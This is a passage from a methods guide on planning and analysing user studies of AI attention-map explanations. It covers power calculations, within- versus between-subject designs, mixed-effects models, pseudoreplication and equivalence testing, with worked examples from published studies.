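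Detectable difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.173 × √(2/50) = 0.086, or 8.6 points

They called their SD conservative, but the observed SDs were 0.237 with fully correct maps and 0.179 with 85% overlap. When the SDs differ, √(SD₁² + SD₂²) replaces SD × √2 in the formula, and the detectable difference becomes about 10 points. The observed difference between these groups was only 6.6 points. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, a new study would need:

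n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.237² + 0.179²) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 126 people per group

A two-tailed test would need about 159. These numbers are for planning a new study and can't be used to estimate how large the true difference was. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

The researchers also planned a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They calculated 89% power for this test if the true loss was zero. With the SDs they observed, power is about 78%, and reaching 80% would take 55 people per group. Even a small real loss greatly increases the sample needed. If the true loss from less correct maps is 5 points, that is only 5 points below the 10-point limit, and the study needs about 219 people per group. Anyone who hopes to show that a map requiring less compute is nearly as good as a better one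 should allow for a small real loss when choosing a sample size.

### Choosing the effect to plan for

Many researchers plan for a standard "medium" effect without asking what difference would matter. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a conversational guide to explanations of an AI for credit limits, assumed f = 0.25, which equals d = 0.5 for two groups. This gave a requirement of 53 people for each of six conditions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, also assumed medium effects and calculated that its tests needed between 100 and 286 people. For some of these tests it gives the medium effect as d = 0.25, but 0.25 is the conventional medium value for f. The confusion matters because a simple two-group comparison needs about 63 people per group to detect d = 0.5 and about 252 to detect d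 = 0.25.

A medium d also corresponds to different score differences in different groups. In the curve experiment, it would be 12 points for people with fully correct maps and 6 points for those with 55% overlap, because the groups' SDs differ. The number of test items also changes d. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed reaction times from 1,020 people who had to recognise words. The d was 0.19 with 20 words per person and 0.87 with 420, although the underlying difference was about 16 milliseconds in both cases, because averaging over more words removed noise. A researcher should therefore plan in percentage points and take d from another study only if that study used a similar number of items.

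Published effects also tend to be too large. Brysbaert explains that with 20 people who each try two conditions, only a d above 0.47 reaches significance. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate from such studies exceeds 0.47. Pilot studies are no better as a guide. Brysbaert shows that studies with about 20 people found values of d ranging from −1.5 to 2.5 for the difference in vocabulary between older and younger adults. A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of the SD. With 10 people, the true SD could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the pilot's.

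Brysbaert suggests a d of 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect of interest in psychology, which would be 6 points for the doctors. It is better to base the smallest effect of interest on what someone will do with the result. If a developer would keep the map only when doctors got at least one more prediction in 20 right, that effect is 5 points, and the study needs 142 doctors per group regardless of the effects reported in the literature.

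Testing who benefits more from the map requires many more participants. To test whether the map helps doctors 5 points more than it helps students, a study needs four groups, and the uncertainty of all four averages adds up. It needs about 283 people per group, or 1,132 in total, compared with 284 for the basic question.

### More trials or more people

People's scores differ partly because some have learned more than others, and partly because anyone's score on a short test involves luck. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the relationship:

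SD of scores = √(variance between people + variance of a single trial ÷ trials per person)

When answers are either right or wrong, the variance of a single trial is p × (1 − p), where p is the person's chance of answering correctly. For someone guessing between two classes, p is 0.5, so their accuracy over 20 trials has an SD of √(0.25 ÷ 20), or 0.11, from luck alone. The same calculation separates luck from real differences in the curve experiment, if all the test items were equally hard.

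| Overlap of highlight and bump | SD of scores | SD from trial noise | SD from real differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.237 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 85% | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.131 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 55% | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Nearly all the variation in scores was due to chance when the maps were least correct. With fully correct maps, participants differed in what they had learned, and a longer test would only have measured those differences more precisely. The next table shows how this affects the smallest difference that a one-tailed test could detect with 80% power.

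| Design | 100% against 85% overlap | 70% against 55% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| As run, with about 50 people per group and 20 test trials | 10.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Twice as many test trials | 9.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Twice as many people | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

Even with unlimited trials per person, the comparison of 100% with 85% would need about 99 people per group to detect a difference of 6.6 points. Adding people helps in both columns because it averages out both luck and real differences between people. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* also finds that adding people gives the greatest power.

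Adding trials is often easier than adding participants, since every new participant needs instructions and training. Baker and colleagues examined a gambling task in which 504 people chose between good and bad decks of cards. Going from 5 to 40 choices per person cut the number of people needed for the same power from 400 to 200. Going from 40 to 100 choices reduced that number only slightly more.

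Extra trials can reduce power if people are still learning. In the gambling task, people preferred the bad decks at first and the good ones later. These preferences nearly cancelled out over the first 60 or so choices, so an analysis of those choices had almost no power. Scores from a training phase have the same problem. In the curve experiment, the group with fully correct maps scored clearly above chance only from about the seventh training trial, so including earlier answers would have diluted its score. Counting only the test trials avoids this.

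### The same people or different people

Instead of comparing two groups, a researcher can test everyone with and without the map and compare each person with herself. The variance of a person's difference is:

Variance of the difference = SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂

Here r is the correlation between the two scores. If people who do well without the map also do well with it, r is high and most of the differences between people cancel out. With equal SDs, the detectable difference is:

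Detectable difference = (z_alpha + z_beta) × SD × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

In this formula, n is the total number of people. The table gives the number of doctors needed to detect a 5-point effect in a two-tailed test with 80% power.

| Design | Correlation between scores | Doctors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | Not applicable | 284 |
| Same doctors in both conditions | 0 | 142 |
| Same doctors in both conditions | 0.2 | 114 |
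| Same doctors in both conditions | 0.5 | 71 |
| Same doctors in both conditions | 0.8 | 29 |

Testing the same doctors in both conditions halves the number of doctors needed, even if their scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated, because each doctor supplies two scores. Brysbaert and Stevens give a similar comparison for an effect size (d) of 0.4, which requires 99 people in each of two groups or 51 people tested in both conditions. Using the same d for both designs assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores.

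*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) recommends effect sizes that include this correlation when the question is about changes within individuals. These are not interchangeable with effect sizes for separate groups. If r is 0.8, dividing the 5-point gain by the SD of the differences gives a d of 0.53, while dividing it by the SD of the scores gives 0.33. A researcher who used the larger value to plan a study with separate groups would recruit far too few participants.

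Short tests limit the correlation between a person's two scores. If people in the curve experiment had taken two 20-trial tests without learning anything in between, their scores would have correlated at about 0.85 with fully correct maps but only 0.21 with 55% overlap, where luck dominated. The number of trials therefore matters more in this design than in a comparison of separate groups, because luck is a large part of the variation that remains once differences between people cancel out.

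Testing the same doctors with and without the map risks carry-over, where what they learn from the map still affects their scores after it is removed. Suppose the map raises scores by 8 points, and doctors who see it first keep 6 of those points afterward. These doctors show a gain of only 2 points, while doctors who start without the map show the full 8. If half the doctors follow each order, the average gain is 5 points, and the study needs 71 people to detect it if each doctor's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A study with two separate groups would need 112 people in total to detect the full 8 points. The repeated design still needs fewer people, but it underestimates the effect by 3 points, and recruiting more doctors would not correct that error.

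Separate groups with and without maps are safer when the question is what people learn about the classifier. Researchers can also teach each person about two classifiers with unrelated rules, showing maps for only one and varying which one across participants. Knowing one rule then doesn't help with the other, although practice at reading maps may still carry over.

In a study with separate groups, testing participants before training recovers some of the lost power. If scores before and after training correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required number by a quarter, from 142 doctors per group to about 106. A pretest would help very little in a task like the one with the curves, because everyone starts by guessing.

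### Many answers from a few experts

Researchers often ask a few experts for many answers, as Carvallo et al. did with five experts and 200 articles each. Someone who dislikes highlighting will rate it low repeatedly, and a researcher can calculate how much less information these repeated ratings provide than the same number of ratings from different people.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar answers from the same person are. It is the variance between people divided by the total variance. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, use it to calculate an effective sample size, where m is the number of answers per person:

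Design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Effective sample size = total number of answers ÷ design effect

Carvallo et al. do not report an intraclass correlation. If it was 0.2, the design effect was 1 + 0.2 × 199, or 40.8, and the 1,000 ratings carried about as much information on the overall average as 25 independent ones. Asking the experts to rate another 200 articles each would have added almost nothing, because with five experts the effective sample size cannot exceed 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25. Recruiting five more experts would have doubled the effective sample size.

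Killip and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a trial in which four doctors recruited 32 patients each. The researcher had calculated that 128 patients would give 80% power. Patients of the same doctor resembled each other only slightly (ρ = 0.017), but this reduced the effective sample to 84 and the power to 61%. To reach 80%, four doctors would have needed nearly 80 patients each, or about 320 in total, while 16 doctors would have needed 10 each. Similarly, if a researcher gives the attention map to whole teams, to keep users without it from seeing it on a colleague's screen, the number of teams matters more than the number of users.

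Killip and colleagues put typical values of ρ at 0.01 to 0.02 for different people in the same group. Repeated ratings by one person are probably much more alike. Even tiny correlations matter in large datasets, such as the records that screening software collects. With a ρ of 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, the true standard errors are about 3.3 times as large as those from an analysis that ignores the grouping, according to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*.

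The design effect is too pessimistic for comparing two displays that every expert used. A harsh expert is harsh about both displays, so her harshness cancels out. The number of experts still matters, because a display may suit some people better than others. Suppose the true difference in ratings between background colour and bars varies between experts with an SD of 0.4, each expert's ratings have an SD of 1.1, and each display appears with 50 of her articles. The standard error of the average difference is:

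√((0.4² + 2 × 1.1² ÷ 50) ÷ 5) = 0.20

With only five experts, a difference has to reach 2.78 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96, because five values give an unreliable estimate of how much experts vary. The displays would therefore have to differ by 0.57 rating points, or by 0.50 even with an unlimited number of articles. If the analysis wrongly treated all the ratings as independent, any difference above 0.19 would count as significant.

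### Test items are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know whether an attention map helps with medical abstracts in general, not only with the 20 in their test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should choose stimuli by the same criteria they use to choose participants, and that they often need more stimuli.

Attention maps may help people a lot with some abstracts and mislead them about others. Suppose the effect varies between abstracts with an SD of 15 points, and everyone sees the same 20 abstracts. The choice of abstracts alone then gives the estimated average effect a standard error of 15 ÷ √20, or 3.4 points. The study cannot detect an average effect below about 9.4 points with 80% power, however many people take part. Using 80 abstracts would halve this limit.

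Instead of having every participant read 80 abstracts, the researcher can prepare a pool of 400 and give each person a different random selection of 20, which lowers the limit to about 2.1 points. But some people will get harder selections than others, which adds noise to their scores, so the selections should contain equal numbers of each label and similar numbers of classifier errors.

The number of items can be the main limit on statistical power even when there are plenty of participants. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores for explanations with people's ratings. The explanations were not heatmaps but descriptions of what change to an input would change the output. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, so the study had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.50 or more. More raters would have made each explanation's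 average rating more precise without increasing the number of explanations.

The paper defends this number by arguing that a score that correlates below 0.30 with people's ratings would have little practical use. That is reasonable, but correlations between 0.30 and 0.50 might be useful, and the study could easily have missed them. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 explanations.

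### When the classifier is rarely wrong

Many of the most important questions about an attention map concern the classifier's mistakes, but a good classifier makes few. In Carvallo et al.'s study, the classifier made about six mistakes in each expert's 200 articles. At that 3% error rate, 54% of participants shown 20 randomly chosen articles would see no errors. Controlled studies often avoid this problem by making half the outputs wrong, as Pafla and colleagues did.

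Suppose experts catch about half the errors they are shown. With six errors each, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, and with 100 errors each, the SD is 5 points. If the experts' underlying abilities also vary with an SD of 15 points, detecting a 10-point improvement requires about 101 experts per group with six errors each, or about 40 per group with 100 errors each.

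The researcher should plan the sample size around performance on errors, because a map that helps people catch errors barely raises their overall accuracy when errors are rare. If a map increases the share of errors people catch by 15 percentage points and changes nothing else, their accuracy on all articles rises by 7.5 points when half the labels are wrong, but by only 0.45 points when 3% are. If scores vary equally in both cases, detecting the smaller gain takes nearly 280 times as many people.

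Adding more errors reduces the number of participants or trials needed but makes the study less realistic. One compromise is to choose the kinds of article that the classifier gets wrong more often. Carvallo et al.'s classifier was right 99% of the time when it labelled an article as a non-randomised trial, but only 83% of the time when it labelled one as a randomised trial. So 200 articles labelled as randomised trials would contain about 34 errors, without changing the classifier's error rate for that label. Users would see an unusual mix of articles, and the result would apply mainly to articles with that label.

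### Simulating the study in advance

Each formula deals with one complication, but a real study may have several at once, such as right-or-wrong answers, participants who fall into two clusters, and a map that works better on some items. A simulation can combine them. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how to run one with free software. The steps for a study of attention maps are as follows.

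1. **State the smallest effect of interest** in percentage points, and decide which items should show it. If the map should help only with errors, put the effect only there.
2. **Describe the variation.** Estimate how much people and items differ, and how much the map's effect differs between them. Use data from earlier studies if possible. For a task like the one with the curves, an average and an SD are not enough. It would be more realistic to have 45% of people score around 0.92 and the rest guess.
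3. **Generate one imaginary study.** The computer draws a right or wrong answer for every person and item.
4. **Analyse it exactly as planned**, including any exclusions. If the plan is a mixed-effects model, which treats both people and items as random samples, use it here too.
5. **Repeat at least 1,000 times**, as Kumle and colleagues recommend. The share of significant results is the power. If it comes out at 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 repetitions and 5.5 with 200.
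6. **Set the effect to zero and run it again.** About 5% of the results should be significant. If 15% are, the analysis is probably ignoring some of the variation, for example by treating repeated answers as independent.
7. **Change the numbers of people and items, and try less favourable assumptions.** Choose a design that still has enough power if people vary more than expected.

The last step is important because power can be very sensitive to guesses. In one of Kumle and colleagues' examples, where people had to tell words from non-words, halving the spread in word frequency changed the estimated power by up to 24%. Kumle and colleagues also advise against calculating power from a study's own results once it is over, because this only restates the p-value.

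Brysbaert and Stevens offer a simpler rule for reaction-time experiments in which everyone completes both conditions. They recommend collecting at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 people and 40 stimuli. They found that an online calculator for designs with random effects for people and items was too optimistic for their data, and used simulations instead. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) is a more recent guide to analysing such data.

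The rule of 1,600 doesn't apply to right-or-wrong answers from separate groups. In each group of the curve experiment, 80 people with 20 test trials each would have given 1,600 answers. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap would still have had 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 points, because each group's answers would have come from just 80 people, who differed greatly in what they had learned.

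## Analysing the data and interpreting a non-significant result

Suppose 100 doctors have each predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new abstracts, and half of the doctors trained with attention maps. The researcher has 2,000 right-or-wrong answers, but they come from only 100 people and 20 abstracts. The analysis has to separate the effect of the maps from differences between doctors and between abstracts.

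### A model for right-or-wrong answers

A mixed-effects logistic model can do this. If p is the probability that a particular doctor predicts the label of a particular abstract correctly, the model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × map + u + w

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The terms on the right are:

- b0, the log-odds for an average doctor on an average abstract without the map
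- b1, the change that comes with the map ("map" is 1 for doctors who trained with maps and 0 for the rest)
- u, a random term for the participant, which is positive for doctors who do better than average
- w, a random term for the item, which is positive for abstracts that are easier than average.

The model assumes that u and w each follow a normal curve centred on 0, and it estimates each curve's width. If b0 is 0.4 and b1 is 0.3, the map raises an average doctor's accuracy from 60% to 67%, and a better doctor's, with u = 1, from 80% to 85%. The same b1 adds fewer percentage points near the top of the scale, so the model never predicts more than 100%. An analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares average percentages directly, can give values above 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of a 90% average with a confidence interval from 65% to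 115%.

Researchers often report b1 as an odds ratio, here e^0.3, or 1.35, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of probabilities. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes an odds ratio of 6.5 as people being 6.5 times as likely to switch to an AI's suggestion with a text explanation as with none. For the reference case in the paper's model, the probability of switching rises from 36% to 79%, which makes switching 2.2 times as likely. It's clearer to report the average difference in percentage points alongside the odds ratio.

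The model above also assumes that the map helps equally with every abstract. To relax this assumption, the researcher can let b1 vary between abstracts and, if every doctor works both with and without the map, between doctors. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) simulated experiments in which the true average effect was zero but the effect varied between clusters of measurements. Analyses that ignored this variation found a significant effect in up to 20% to 50% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

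Ratings should be analysed with an ordinal version of the model, which uses only their order, because the step from 1 to 2 on a scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used logistic models for accuracy and an ordinal model for confidence ratings. Both kinds of model included random terms for participants and items.

### Treating repeated answers as independent

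Analysing individual answers without a term for the participant can make a non-significant result look significant. In the curve experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people who saw maps with 85% overlap scored 0.066 lower than people who saw fully correct maps. Baer and colleagues compared the scores of 51 people in each group and got p = 0.059. If they had treated the 1,020 test answers in each group as independent, the standard error would have fallen from 0.042 to 0.021, and p would have been about 0.0008. The same data would then have looked like strong evidence that a small loss of correctness harms understanding.

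Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives a smaller example with ten rats, each tested on three days. Treating the 30 measurements as independent gives p = 0.045, but the same test statistic gives p = 0.069 when the sample size is correctly set to ten rats. Lazic also shows that with ten observations in each of two groups, and a correlation of 0.30 between observations in the same group, a standard test finds a false difference 37% of the time. He found pseudoreplication, the error of treating dependent observations as independent, in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and another 36% gave too little information to tell.

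The study of attention maps in Epistemonikos may have the same problem. Carvallo et al. analysed their experts' ratings with a two-way ANOVA, with article type and display as the factors. They mention no term for the expert, although all 1,000 records came from five people. They report that experts found text brightness more helpful than bars for non-randomised trials, but the difference was only 0.40 points. With the variation assumed in the earlier planning example, this is too small to detect reliably with five experts, so it may not hold for other doctors. The 0.83-point gap between background colour and bars for systematic reviews is more convincing.

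Even a mixed model estimates the variation between experts poorly when there are so few of them. A simple alternative is to average each expert's ratings for each display and compare the five pairs of averages. This loses some information, but makes it clear that the sample size is five rather than 1,000.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the map had no effect. If the result is non-significant, the map may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

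*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) shows why the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. In the study, 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for photographs of birds. The classifier, CHM-Corr, compares small patches of a photograph with patches of training images. In the static version, participants saw five training images of the predicted species, with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, CHM-Corr++, they could also choose which patches the classifier used and see whether its prediction changed. The paper calls this choice "attention", but participants saw no attention weights.

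People were right 73.57% of the time with the interactive version and 72.68% with the static one (t = −0.321, p = 0.749). The size of the difference divided by the size of t gives the standard error:

Standard error = 0.89 ÷ 0.321 = 2.8 points

Rough 95% interval = 0.89 ± 1.96 × 2.8 = −4.5 to +6.3 points

The data fit a loss of four points, no effect, or a gain of six points. A six-point gain would be more than one extra correct decision in 20. The p-value of 0.749 means that if the two versions were equally good, about three quarters of such studies would find a difference at least as large as the one observed, by chance. It does not mean that there is a 75% chance of no effect.

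The real uncertainty is probably greater. The 18 people made 70 submissions of 20 decisions each, and the reported t fits an analysis that treated the submissions as if they came from 70 people. If each person used only one version, and submissions by the same person were correlated at 0.3, the interval would run from about −6.5 to +8.3. Nguyen and colleagues write that interactivity gave little to no benefit, but the study is too small to support this. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either version was better than the photograph and label alone.

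When a study with 90% power to detect a certain effect finds a null result, some researchers argue that the true effect is probably smaller than that. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, no longer recommend this argument, because researchers can now test directly whether the effect is smaller.

### Pairing two tests

The direct approach is to choose a margin before collecting data and test whether the results rule out an effect that large. Baer and colleagues chose a margin of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 test items. For each pair of groups, they ran an ordinary difference test and a non-inferiority test:

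t for a difference = difference ÷ standard error

t for non-inferiority = (difference + 0.10) ÷ standard error

The difference is the less correct group's score minus the other group's. With groups of about 50 and one-tailed tests at the 5% level, the first t shows a loss if it is below about −1.66, and the second rules out a loss of 0.10 if it is above 1.66.

When comparing 85% with 100% overlap, the standard error is √(0.179² ÷ 51 + 0.237² ÷ 51), or 0.0416. The first t is −0.066 ÷ 0.0416 = −1.59, and the second is 0.034 ÷ 0.0416 = 0.82. Neither passes its threshold, so the comparison is inconclusive. The 95% interval, from −0.148 to 0.017, includes both zero and a loss of 0.10.

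In the comparison of 55% with 70%, the scores varied less between people, and the standard error is 0.0259. Testing the difference against zero gives t = −0.019 ÷ 0.0259 = −0.73, so there is no sign of a loss. Testing it against a loss of 0.10 gives t = 0.081 ÷ 0.0259 = 3.13, which rules out a loss of that size. The two tests together have four possible outcomes.

| Significant loss? | Loss of 0.10 ruled out? | Baer and colleagues' term | Example |
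|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction | 70% against 100%, a loss of 0.146 |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable | None in this study |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference | 55% against 70%, a loss of 0.019 |
| No | No | Inconclusive | 85% against 100%, a loss of 0.066 |

The term "meaningful reduction" is too strong. It is also applied to the comparison of 70% with 85% overlap, where the loss is 0.081 but the interval runs from −0.142 to −0.019. The true loss could therefore be only 0.02, far below the 0.10 margin. The tests show only that there was some loss, which may or may not have been large enough to matter. To show that a loss exceeds 0.10, the whole interval would have to lie below −0.10.

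The finding of no meaningful difference between 55% and 70% overlap should also be interpreted cautiously. People with 70% overlap scored only 0.544, so a loss of 0.10 would have put the 55% group at 0.444. That is below chance, and could happen only if the maps led people towards wrong answers. The test was therefore almost certain to rule out a loss that large. Before running a non-inferiority test, the researcher should check that the better group scores well above chance.

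### Testing for a worthwhile gain

Most people who test an attention map want to know whether it helps enough to keep. Suppose a developer would keep it for a gain of 5 points. The researcher can then subtract the worthwhile gain instead of adding a tolerable loss:

t for a worthwhile gain = (observed gain − 5) ÷ standard error

If this t is below about −1.66, the study rules out a gain of 5 points or more, and the developer can drop the map. If it is above 1.66, the gain is probably larger than 5 points. Between these values, the study doesn't show whether the gain reaches 5 points, even if an ordinary test shows that the map helps.

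In the bird study, a 5-point gain from interactivity remains possible, since t = (0.89 − 5) ÷ 2.8 = −1.5. If the 70 submissions were independent, a 10-point gain is ruled out, since t = (0.89 − 10) ÷ 2.8 = −3.3. A developer who needs a 5-point gain therefore can't tell from this result whether interactivity is enough, but one who needs 10 points can conclude that it isn't.

An equivalence test is appropriate when a loss would matter as much as a gain, because it checks both directions. It supports equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

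The margin should be the smallest effect of interest from the planning stage. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for choosing one could use the smallest effect that their study has enough power to detect. The margin then depends on the budget, so a small study would count larger effects as "no meaningful effect". Changing the margin afterwards is worse, because almost any null result becomes conclusive if the margin is wide enough. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), which uses simulated users to evaluate chatbots, cautiously added a stricter margin after choosing its main one, and calls a result undetermined if the two margins lead to different verdicts.

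When the answers are analysed with the logistic model, the researcher should convert the estimated effect into percentage points before comparing it with the margin. Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a stated prior belief about the effect and can give the probability that the gain is below 5 points. Many people mistake a p-value for this kind of probability.

### When some people learn the rule and others don't

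An average score may describe almost none of the users. Suppose everyone starts by guessing, at 50%. With one map, a fifth of users learn the rule and score 90%, while the rest stay at 50%. With another, everyone gets a weak hint and scores 58%. Both groups average 58%, but only the first includes people who learned how the classifier decides.

The scores in the curve experiment fell into two clusters, so the proportion of people who learned the rule describes them better than an average does. Such clusters also matter for the mixed model, because its participant term assumes a single normal distribution, with most people near the middle.

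Researchers should therefore plot every participant's score and report how many passed a cutoff chosen in advance and high enough that guessing rarely reaches it. They should also report the average, because the pass count treats scores of 15 and 5 alike as failures.

Comparing only the participants who learned the rule is a mistake because it can make a helpful map look harmful. If the map helps weaker participants learn the rule, the successful participants in the map group will include more of them, and may therefore have a lower average than the few strong participants who succeeded without a map.

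### When the model is right and when it is wrong

An overall average can also hide a shift towards accepting more labels, which raises accuracy when the classifier is right and lowers it when it is wrong. To test for this, the researcher can extend the model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × map + b2 × wrong + b3 × map × wrong + u + w

Here "wrong" is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if right. The map's effect is b1 when the label is right and b1 + b3 when it is wrong. If b3 differs from zero, a single estimate of the map's effect is misleading.

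*QED* (2020), which studied explanations other than attention maps, fitted a model of this kind to 14,115 judgements that 354 people made about answers to 100 questions. The detailed explanations it proposed significantly reduced people's accuracy on correct answers but raised it on incorrect ones. The random terms varied more between questions (a standard deviation of 0.90) than between people (0.63). If people got 70% right on an average question, they would get 85% right on a question one standard deviation easier and 49% on one that much harder, so leaving out the item term would have been a serious mistake.

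Users can rate an explanation as helpful even when it misleads them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by large language models and found that the type users rated most helpful also led them to accept more wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high as with the comparison type (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70).

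In the bird study, the split results show no such trade-off, but their intervals are even wider than the overall one. These intervals were calculated for this report from the published standard deviations, again treating submissions as independent.

| Classifier's original label | Static | Interactive | Difference, in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% | +1.58 | −4.3 to +7.5 |
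| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% | −0.74 | −9.1 to +7.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how accurately people judged the classifier's original label after redirecting the classifier. When the label was right, people judged it correctly 90.80% of the time if the classifier stuck to it and 75.21% if it changed its prediction. Their accuracy was lowest, at 52.55%, when the label was wrong and the classifier stuck to it. People apparently took a stable prediction as a sign that it was right. This is plausible, but the photographs weren't randomly assigned to stable and unstable predictions, and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

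### Checking whether people used the map

People can't learn anything from a map they ignore. Spillner and colleagues had people predict whether university students would complete their studies or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which details about the student had mattered, shown as text, a bar chart or coloured highlighting in the data table. None of the explanations used attention weights.

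In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. At first this seemed to show that hardly anyone had taken the study seriously, but participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study. The researchers concluded that the hidden check was badly designed. It was in the easiest task, where everyone had already made the right choice and the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to read on.

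People made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. Highlighting, the format closest to an attention map, took less time than the chart or the text and had no significant effect on whether people changed their minds. But time is a poor measure of whether people used an explanation, because a glance may be enough for a heatmap and people spend longer on difficult cases. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds.

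What people do with the map is better evidence. In Arora and colleagues' editing task, researchers could see whether participants changed the highlighted words first. In a prediction task, researchers can ask participants after the main test which words the maps usually marked.

If 40% of people use the map and gain 10 points, and the rest ignore it and gain nothing, the average gain is only 4 points. The main analysis should still include everyone, so that it measures the effect of offering the map. Removing the people who ignored it loses the benefit of random assignment, because those who remain may be more diligent than the people in the group without maps. An extra analysis of the people who used the map can suggest why the effect was small.

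### Multiple tests, exclusions and preregistration

A study with several groups and measures involves several tests, each of which could give a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Holm's method keeps this chance at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 5, the second with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

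Baer and colleagues did not correct their five difference tests, arguing that each addressed a separate question. Correction would not have changed their conclusions, because the three significant p-values (0.00002, 0.0001 and 0.006) all pass Holm's thresholds of 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167. For larger studies, *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* offers a reasonable rule. It names one main measure for each preregistered question, with a single documented exception, and leaves that measure uncorrected. It applies Holm's method within related groups of the remaining confirmatory tests.

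If researchers exclude participants after random assignment, they should apply the same rules to every group. They should also report how many people each rule removed from each group, and the result with everyone included.

The preregistration should specify the statistical model's formula, the margin, the cutoff for having learned the rule, and the separate analysis of right and wrong labels. It should also specify what the researcher will do if the software can't fit the model, which often happens when a model has many random terms. Otherwise, the researcher could try simpler models until one produces the result they want.

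### Which claim each result permits

The 95% intervals below are invented. They show the gain in percentage points from an attention map over no map, and the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points. The last five rows describe patterns that can change how an interval should be interpreted.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| +6 to +12 | The map gives a worthwhile gain on this task |
| +1 to +9 | The map helps, but perhaps too little to be worthwhile |
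| +1 to +4 | The map helps, but too little to be worthwhile |
| −3 to +3 | Any gain or loss is smaller than 5 points |
| −4 to +8 | The study can't tell whether the map helps, harms or does nothing |
| −9 to −2 | The map harms performance on this task |
| Accuracy rises on right labels and falls by a similar amount on wrong ones | The map makes people accept more labels, with no sign that they can better tell right from wrong |
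| More people pass the cutoff with the map, while the rest stay at chance | The map helps some people learn the rule |
| No gain, and few people looked at the map | Offering the map in this way did not detectably help, and its content remains largely untested |
| No gain, and an ideal map brings none either | The task, display or sample size may have prevented any map from showing a benefit |
| No gain in accuracy, but higher self-ratings | The map raised perceived understanding, with no evidence that it raised demonstrated understanding |
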